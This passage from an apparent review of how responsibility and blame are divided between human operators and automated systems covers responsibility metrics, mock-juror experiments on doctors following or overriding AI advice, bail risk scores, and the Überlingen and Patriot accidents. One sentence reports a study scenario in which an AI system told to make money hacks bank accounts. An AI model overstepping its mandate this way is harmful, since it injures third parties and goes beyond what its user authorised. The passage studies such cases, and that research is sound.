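An operator with a share of zero may still have made the difference that day, since the milk would have survived if nobody had pressed the button. An older model by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern accounts for this by scoring a person's responsibility as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action became decisive. The dairy operator's action was already decisive, so N is 0 and the score is 1. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) takes a related approach, comparing an action with its alternative and allowing for what each party could have known.

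Douer and Meyer reply that Chockler and Halpern's model is for assessing one known event, while a designer needs to know how much the person will contribute on average across many future events. That is a fair defence of the share as a design tool. It also means that the dairy operator's share of zero is a weak answer to managers who were asking about one particular morning.

The share also counts unpredictability as a contribution, whatever its source. An operator who tosses a coin has a share of 1, while one who does the opposite of every recommendation has a share of 0, because every action can still be predicted from the machine's log. An operator who rejects one recommendation in ten at random can have the same share, 0.47, as one who rejects exactly the bad ones. A commander who rewarded a high share might therefore just get more pointless overrides. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026)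 reports a similar weakness in a related measure of human contribution to AI-assisted writing, which gives too much credit for rare strings of text that a writer could copy.

A low share can also be the operator's fault. An operator who approves everything without looking at the evidence has a measured share of zero, even in a job where a rational person's share would be 87%. A commander can therefore learn more from comparing the measured share with the theoretical one than from either figure alone, because a measured share far below the theoretical one suggests neglect and one far above it suggests meddling.

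The formula credits the machine with everything the operator does not contribute, and it leaves out the people who design the machine or decide how it is used. In the second student experiment, changing only the aid's threshold moved the students' measured share from 43% to 85%. In a real organisation, someone chooses that threshold. A rescue commander who bought the drones, set their alarm level and gave the operator thirty seconds to object would have influenced every action, but the formula would give the commander no share. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that developers may bear some of the responsibility, but their calculation divides it only between the operator and the machine.

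An operator's causal share of an outcome does not settle who deserves blame or who is liable. Douer and Meyer keep these senses of responsibility apart and offer their figures as evidence for courts and regulators to consider. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that records of who contributed what to work done with AI can inform a decision about accountability but cannot replace it. A percentage may also sound more definite than it is. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted research, warns that a split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless it specifies the quantity measured. A court told that an operator's share was 8% would need to know that the figure describes how predictable the operator was over many decisions.

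Averages are especially misleading about rare overrides. An operator who follows the drones 99% of the time has a share of 0.08, even if the one override in a hundred decisions keeps the crew away from a gas explosion. The formula is based on how often the operator departs from the machine's advice, not on what was at stake each time.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures to deal with single events. The first is how much of the information behind a past decision came from the person, and the second is how reasonable the decision was given that information. In the paper's example, one case in five is a real problem, and a machine detects 69% of problems and raises a false alarm in 7% of the other cases. The machine raises an alarm, which alone implies a 72% chance of a problem, while the operator's own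 observation alone implies 1%. Correctly combined, the two imply 8%. The operator rejects the alarm, but the problem turns out to be real.

The combined figure of 8% is much closer to the operator's 1% than to the machine's 72%, so the operator supplied most of the information. Douer and Meyer put the operator's share at 79%, although the machine is the more sensitive detector. The decision to reject the alarm ended badly, but it was still the right one and scores 1, or fully reasonable. With 10 points for a correct decision, −10 for a false alarm and −20 for a missed problem, rejecting the alarm was worth an average of 7.6 points and accepting it −8.4.

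This is a real improvement because it judges the operator on what they knew and what was at stake. However, the reasonableness score has a technical flaw. It compares exponentials of the expected points, so it depends on the units. In the example, accepting the alarm scores practically zero, but counting the same points in tens raises the score to about 0.2. Douer and Meyer note that most scores come out close to 0 or 1.

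The practical difficulty is greater, because to use either measure an investigator must know what the operator observed and how strongly it supported one conclusion. After a failed rescue, the drones' log would still contain the heat reading from the school, but there would be no record that the operator had glanced at the sunlit metal roof.

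## Who is blamed for following or overriding a machine, and does that sway the operator?

Commanders, journalists and jurors judge a failed decision by their own sense of what a person working with a machine should have done. They rarely know everything the operator noticed, and they do not calculate how much the operator and the machine each contributed to the failure. An operator who can guess their verdict has a reason to make whichever choice will attract less blame, even when the other choice is more likely to save someone.

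### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash so that the people inside survive. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest operator.

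One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not display the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they overrode the automatic system by switching off backup pumps it had correctly started, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

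Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but its report also said that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

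Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that a story about their mistakes leaves out the managers, designers and regulators who shaped what the operators could see and do. A few famous accidents can show that this happens, but not how often.

Elish also describes a case where the operators were not blamed. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign of the fault was that patients felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects blame to fall on operators mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident, when little else is known.

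### Blame after a handover

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested whether Americans eligible for jury service blame the human too readily. In the first experiment, 30 people read about 16 crashes in which a self-driving car had told its driver to take over before the crash. Avery varied how out of practice the driver was, how difficult the conditions were and how long the driver had been in control.

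Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5, and no version of the crash averaged more than 28. The results hardly changed when Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers (12.5) or the company that made it (15.4). In a further group of 35 people, questions about cause, blame and legal liability produced much the same answers as the question about fault.

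Some of this blame may have been reasonable, because in certain versions the driver had held the wheel for half an hour or more before crashing. The experiment also had no version in which a human handed over the wheel, so it could not show that the machine affected the blame.

In Avery's second experiment, 130 participants read about a judge who set bail at $40,000, as an adviser had recommended, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant, a young Black man, could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the court dismissed the charges. Auditors later suspected racial bias. Half of the participants read that the adviser was an AI system, and half that it was a human expert with an equally good record.

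Participants rated who was to blame on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). The average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert, and the average for the expert did not differ reliably from an even split. Following the AI therefore protected the judge from blame less than following a person did. Avery attributes this to people's reluctance to blame something they think incapable of moral judgement. Participants rated the AI at 17.6 out of 100 for the moral capacity the task required, compared with 50.5 for the expert and 63.4 for the judge.

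In a final experiment with 80 people, every adviser was an AI, and half of the participants also read about research on why people perform badly after a machine hands over to them. Those who read it averaged 49.4, and the others averaged 38.3. The text stated plainly that such handovers set people up to fail, so it nearly gave participants the answer. The experiment shows that blame can shift, but a neutral expert witness might shift it less.

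Observers may also blame people for not using an available override. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) summarises a psychology paper in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into another vehicle. They condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode that the owner had chosen not to use. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both cases, but less so when there was a manual mode. Similar stories about surgical robots, X-ray readings and investments produced the same pattern.

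A cancel button on the rescue operator's screen could have the same effect. If the drones send the crew to the wrong building, people may ask why the operator did not press it, even if thirty seconds was too short to find a reason to.

Observers blame the machine when it picks the harmful method itself. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The user had given an innocent order and had no chance to approve the method, whereas an operator who confirms each address has that chance.

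### Does a machine's advice deflect blame?

Avery compared one adviser with another, but someone deciding whether to consult a machine also needs to know how people judge decisions made without advice. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT, reports experiments on biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, by about as much as when a human adviser had, even though they expected algorithms to be rather inaccurate in these fields.

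The difference between human and machine advisers is small in other research too. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers attributed slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (37.8) than to an AI one (35.7) when someone had followed selfish advice. When the person had defied the advice, it made no difference whether a human or an AI had written it.

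*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* reports no protection from following an algorithm. In two experiments on three representative American samples, people assessed a judge who either agreed or disagreed with an algorithm, and neither choice changed blame in the way the researchers had predicted. A judge or operator who follows a machine to avoid blame may therefore not be protected, and could expect about the same protection from a colleague's advice.

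### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

The effect is clearer in medicine, where several teams have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a cancer patient whose hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest drug doses. In different versions of the case, the system recommended either the standard dose or one five times larger, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

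Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint. In both studies, participants rated from 1 to 7 to what extent a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less blame.

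| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' third rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

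Among the Americans, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 and 0.29, and the two effects add up. A doctor who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice had neither benefit and received the lowest rating in all four groups. A doctor who rejected unusual advice gained from giving the standard dose but lost the benefit of agreeing with the AI, and so was rated no better than one who accepted the advice.

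The benefit of agreeing with the AI shrank by about two thirds between the two American studies. People may have become less impressed by AI, but differences in recruitment could also explain the drop. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and Tacconelli and colleagues analysed only about half of their American participants.

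Missing something that a machine has found is riskier for a doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had overlooked an abnormality. The table gives the results for a stroke patient with bleeding in the brain.

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
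|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleeding; no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

The harsher verdict on the radiologist who disagreed with the AI may be reasonable. Bleeding that the AI found was visible on the scan, so a careful radiologist might have seen it, whereas bleeding that the AI also missed was probably hard to see. But the lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, suspects that the verdict was harsher because people tend to think of AI as magic that never errs. The effect of giving jurors the error rate supports him, since it suggests that they had expected too much of the AI.

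The same team later tested whether a radiologist could disagree with an AI with less legal risk. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly dismissed an AI warning. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The mistake and the harm were identical, so the jurors were responding to how the radiologist had reached the decision.

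In these cases, following a machine protects people best when the machine recommends normal practice and when those judging them know that it makes mistakes. The protection is rarely complete, and the cheese factory's operator would still have received some blame for obeying a false alert. Overriding protects people less well. At best, it did the doctors no extra harm when the AI had recommended something unusual, and it did the radiologist less harm after an independent first look at the evidence. A correct override usually protects the operator by preventing the accident, so no jury hears about it and the operator may get little credit.

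### What anticipated blame should do

An operator who expects these reactions can work out which choice carries less blame. Let p be the operator's probability that the machine is right, F the blame for following a wrong recommendation, and V the blame for overriding a right one. Assume that nobody blames a decision that turns out well. The average blame for following is then (1 − p) × F, and for overriding it is p × V. An operator who wants only to minimise blame overrides when

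p × V < (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p < F ÷ (F + V).

If the blame for wrongly overriding the machine (V) equals the blame for wrongly following it (F), the threshold is 0.5, and the operator overrides whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If V is three times F, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the operator overrides only when the machine is more than 75% likely to be wrong.

An operator who wanted to minimise harm would use the same formula but replace the blame for each mistake with the harm it does. For the school with the hot metal roof, the drones' chance of being right was 0.4. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5 and the operator should override. But if the commander is three times as angry about a wrong override as about wrongly following the drones, the threshold for blame is 0.25. An operator minimising blame will then follow the drones, sending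 the crew to the wrong building in 12 of every 20 such cases instead of 8.

Unequal blame changes the operator's choice only if p, the operator's estimate of the probability that the drones are right, is between the two thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5. An operator who is 90% sure that the drones are right will follow them with either threshold, and one who is 10% sure will override them. Unequal blame also does no harm if it is proportional to the damage each error causes. If wrongly overriding the drones did three times as much damage as wrongly following them, 0.25 would be the correct threshold.

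Blaming operators equally for wrongly following and wrongly overriding a machine can be a mistake when one error does more harm than the other. Suppose the drones recommend a route past the leaking gas main as safe. Wrongly following them could kill the crew, while wrongly overriding them would only force a detour. If wrongly following is nine times as bad, the operator should override unless the route is at least 90% likely to be safe (9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9). A commander who criticises both errors equally lowers that threshold to 50%, so an operator who thinks the route is 80% likely to be safe will send the crew.

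Blame can also push someone to follow one kind of advice and reject another. For a radiologist who dismisses a correct AI warning, take V as 75, the percentage of mock jurors who found against such a radiologist. Following a false warning leads only to an unnecessary test, so assume that F is 5. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 80, or about 0.06, and the radiologist will act on almost any warning. When the AI gives an all-clear, following it carries the greater risk of blame. F is then 50, V is 5, and the threshold is about 0.91, so the radiologist will order a test unless the all-clear is very likely to be right. In both cases, blame favours more testing. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers quoted by Penn State, makes the same complaint about warnings, saying that radiologists' caution causes patients extra tests and anxiety.

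Stricter accountability does not move the threshold if F and V increase by the same proportion, but it can make checking more worthwhile. If p is 0.4 and both kinds of blame are 10, an operator expects an average blame of 4 from overriding, which checking could reduce to zero if it revealed the truth. Doubling both kinds of blame doubles that possible reduction to 8. A commander can therefore give operators a stronger reason to check by being stricter, but must also balance the two kinds of blame for operators to choose well when checking leaves them unsure.

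The calculation so far assumes that people always discover mistakes. If they discover a wrong override only one time in four, the average blame for one is a quarter of V, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when F and V are equal. An operator who cared only about blame would then override far too often.

### Judges who receive risk scores

Courts provide field evidence on whether people respond to blame in this way, although only by analogy with robot command. American judges often decide whether a defendant must pay money, called bail, to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can know when a judge has kept someone in jail who would have behaved well.

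Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A checklist, based mostly on criminal history, scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. Court officers told judges by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scoring did not change, and high-risk cases received no recommendation. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

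In Albright's model, a judge weighs the drawbacks of detaining a defendant against the criticism that would follow if the defendant were released and caused trouble. If the recommendation only gave judges a defendant's risk level, it should have changed nothing, because they could already find that out. If it moved some of the blame to the legislature, releases should have become more common.

Releases without money bail rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk group. Part of the increase came from the law requiring judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously ignored in about a fifth of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased such releases by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Such releases also rose by about 15 percentage points among people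 facing minor charges with no risk factors, for whom the score could have added little to what the judge already knew.

The data show that recommendations changed judges' decisions, but they are weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason. Judges may have released more people because they accepted the legislature's right to set policy, or because following the recommendation saved them from having to give a reason. Albright's direct evidence on motive is anecdotal, such as reports that New York judges routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to.

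Albright also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest gave judges no information about the next defendant, so fear of criticism is a plausible explanation, though the news could also have made crime seem more likely.

An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This does not necessarily contradict Albright's Kentucky result, which counted first bail decisions rather than people in jail. A large shift in first decisions can occur without an equally large fall in detention, because some defendants can pay money bail and leave, and a judge may later change the terms.

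Pressure to follow an algorithm can help or harm decisions, depending on how good the operator's overrides are. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Pressure to follow the algorithm would probably have improved those judges' decisions, but it would do more harm when an operator can see something the machine has missed.

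Bail judges and robot operators are most alike in the protection from blame that a recommendation gives them. A judge can point to the legislature, and a rescue operator can point to a commander who bought the drones and told everyone to trust them. The pressure to decide is less alike. Bail judges take a few minutes over each case and often answer to voters, whereas an operator may have seconds and answers to a commander who can ask for a full account the next morning.

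A machine can also change decisions by exposing people's mistakes. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examined professional tennis before and after tournaments let players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. Umpires called balls near the line "in" 49.0% of the time with Hawk-Eye review and 42.8% without it. With review, they miscalled fewer balls that had landed in and more that had landed out.

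The threshold formula predicts this kind of change if one mistake becomes more embarrassing than the other. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, which may be why umpires became more reluctant to call balls out. In tennis the machine overrules the human, so the study offers little evidence about when operators override machines. But it suggests that experienced officials, working in public for high stakes, change which errors they make when someone can prove them wrong.

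### When someone else will review the decision

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, varied whether people could expect a review while keeping everything else much the same. They asked participants to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on a business loan application, where they could expect an outsider to examine it.

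Participants made a first estimate, saw another from either a website's algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final figure. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice. Someone who started at $300,000, saw $400,000 and finished at $350,000 would have moved halfway.

When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people reporting a value the goal of being either objective or accurate. Those who aimed for objectivity preferred the algorithm over the agent more strongly than those who aimed for accuracy. People therefore seem to favor an algorithm partly because its advice looks impartial, which is useful to someone who expects to be questioned.

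The advantage weakened when participants learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This information increased their reliance on the human agent in both situations. It also increased their reliance on the algorithm, but less when they had to report the value than when they were deciding whether to sell. People who expect to defend a figure may think harder about the times the algorithm was wrong. A commander who publishes the drones' error rate might similarly make the drones a less attractive excuse.

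Findings from a house valuation task apply to robot command mainly when the operator has time to write a report. The participants faced no real lender, and moving towards the advice was neither right nor wrong in itself, so the experiment shows what people relied on but not whether they decided better. The expected review was also not the only difference between the two tasks, because a loan applicant has a motive to name a high value.

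### Handing a decision to a machine

The money-sharing experiments suggested that some people may use a machine because they expect it to take part of the blame. Research on observers suggests this strategy is unreliable. Advice from an AI sometimes reduces blame, but observers blamed the owners of the autonomous cars more when the owners had chosen the automatic mode than when they'd had no alternative.

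Working with a machine may not make people feel less responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people who work with an AI system take more responsibility for a bad outcome than people who work with a colleague. In its first experiment, participants imagined assessing loan applications with one or the other, a task that put nobody at risk. Caspar's commanders showed a similar tendency with a robot in one of two studies, but that robot only obeyed orders.

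Even an operator who expects to take the blame may fail to act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility while the automation was on. Their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Those who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Operators can weigh possible blame only when they realise they have a decision to make. Blame can therefore help explain why an operator obeys a doubtful recommendation, but not why one overlooks a problem that the machine did not flag.

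The commander, not the rescue operator, decides whether to involve a machine and how long the operator has to object. If people judge a rescue as they judged the autonomous cars, giving the operator a cancel button could shift blame to the operator from those who chose the system, even if nobody intended it. Observers in these experiments were not asked to divide blame between an operator and a commander, so the size of that shift is unknown.

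## What do accident investigations show about divided authority?

In most of the experiments on blame, people judged one operator and one machine. Official accident investigators can also question the managers who staffed the shift and the officers who gave the orders, and they can often use flight recorders to establish to the second who did what. In a mid-air collision in 2002 and two missile launches in 2003, people and machines shared the authority to act, and the rules or the crews' training left it unclear who had final authority.

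### Two instructions for one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. They had been flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and an air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

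Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. It tracks other aircraft by their radio transponders, warns the crew of traffic and, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself, and its designers assume that the pilots will respond within five seconds.

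The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | He finishes, and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
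| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's instructor acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either instruction to the Tupolev could have prevented the collision. According to the BFU, the controller's order to descend would have worked if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. If the Tupolev's crew had obeyed TCAS, their aircraft would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended.

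The airline's documents named the Tupolev's commander as the pilot in the left seat, who was flying, but the Russian aviation ministry's documents named the instructor on his right, who was familiarising him with the approach to Barcelona. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command. When TCAS announced "climb, climb", a copilot in a spare seat, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out the instruction. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second order cut the discussion short. The copilot spoke up again eight seconds before the collision. He had the least authority in the cockpit, but he was apparently the only person there who understood how important the TCAS instruction was.

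The instructor's choice seems less strange given what he knew. In the dark, nobody could judge the Boeing's height or path by eye. The controller told him it was at 36,000 feet, so descending seemed to lead away from it, but it had already left that level. The controller also said it was to the right when it was to the left, and the instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and according to the airline, its pilots had never had to respond to a real TCAS instruction.

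### Which instruction came first?

Under the rules in 2002, a crew could have found support for following either TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. A technical annex warned pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but did not bind either airline. The manufacturer called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's own manual described obeying controllers and keeping a lookout as the most important protection against collisions, but another passage prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS.

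The rules on responsibility caused a further problem. Once an aircraft left its assigned level to follow TCAS, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The Zurich controller's responsibility for keeping these two apart therefore ended about 35 seconds before they collided. He did not know this, and he repeated his order to the Tupolev after the Boeing's descent had already undermined his authority. No automatic link sent TCAS instructions to the ground, his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's radio report came while an Airbus was calling him on another frequency.

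In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. The best argument for this rule is that TCAS coordinates both aircraft and recalculates every second, whereas a controller may be speaking to only one crew and relying on older information. Each crew also needs to predict what the other will do. The BFU had argued that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.

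TCAS takes precedence over the controller only from the time it issues an instruction until the conflict is over. How well this rule works also depends on the software. In 2002, TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only when the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height. These two descended almost level with each other. A later version handles that situation better.

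A clear rule does not guarantee that crews will follow it, either. In a near miss that Swiss investigators reported in 2013, one crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to obeying the controller. The two aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

A similar rule could work for the rescue drones if they were steering two crews away from each other in thick smoke and the operator could see neither. It would be a bad rule for choosing between the school and the market, because there the operator can see the sunlit roof that is misleading the drones.

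### Alone in the control room

The controller noticed the conflict only 43 seconds before the collision. He would have had to order the descent a minute earlier to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

The Zurich control centre had rostered two controllers for the night, but one had gone to rest in a lounge out of earshot. No written rule allowed this, but management had tolerated it for years. The remaining controller was covering all of Zurich's airspace while guiding a delayed Airbus to nearby Friedrichshafen airport. He had to move between two workstations whose radar screens used different scales.

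Technicians were also changing the computer system that night. Their work removed a visual alarm that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the controller did not know it was gone. They had disconnected the main telephone lines, and a fault in the backup system stopped him from reaching Friedrichshafen. He had not read the notices about the work, but they did not explain its effects. A separate audible alarm went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

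Other people had information or skills that could have helped. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an alarm more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times. The rules did not let them direct aircraft in Zurich's area without first consulting the controller they could not reach. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU thought this would probably have failed, partly because neither crew may have been listening to it. In Zurich, a technical expert and an extra system manager were on duty, but nobody had told the controller that they could assist him. The assistants in the control room avoided commenting on how controllers worked because some controllers resented it.

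The controller had also been alone at his sector in May 2001, when two aircraft came too close together. The company responded by talking with him for 30 minutes and adding a new distance scale to the radar screens, but it continued to leave one controller alone at night.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. It also named the contradictory rules and the managers' tolerance of the night-time arrangement as causes. German law limits such investigations to preventing further accidents, and the report states that it does not assign blame or liability. The press still read it as assigning blame, as in Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* identified Skyguide, the controller's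 employer, as the most widely criticised party, and reported that the company accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. Swiss prosecutors later charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. In 2007, a court convicted four of them and acquitted the other four. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth person was fined. The court therefore punished people who had organised the work, whereas in Elish's moral crumple zone the nearest operator takes the blame. But the controller was dead by then, so the verdict does not show whether a court would have convicted him too.

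### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception).

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an American system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operated lower in the atmosphere, where it had to distinguish missiles from many aircraft, and its software could fail badly at this in unusual situations. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the Army used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and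 gained great confidence in it.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for such missiles covered types used worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend.

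The battery's crew checked electronically whether the aircraft was friendly but got no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

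The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, more than the ten seconds that Cummings gives for vetoing the computer's solution. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, rather than failing to stop an automatic launch. But the minute was of limited use to them because they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry concluded that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence and listed those rules among the factors that contributed to the accident. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, presented the findings to Parliament and said that "no single cause was to blame".

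The second shootdown happened because commanders had tried to add a human check. After losing the Tornado, they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor instead shot down a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot. Hawley believes the interceptor's own seeker found the aircraft.

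The officer had the authority to give that order, but he either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted. He thought the warning signs seemed obvious to the board only because it knew the result, and that the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

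### Supervision in name only

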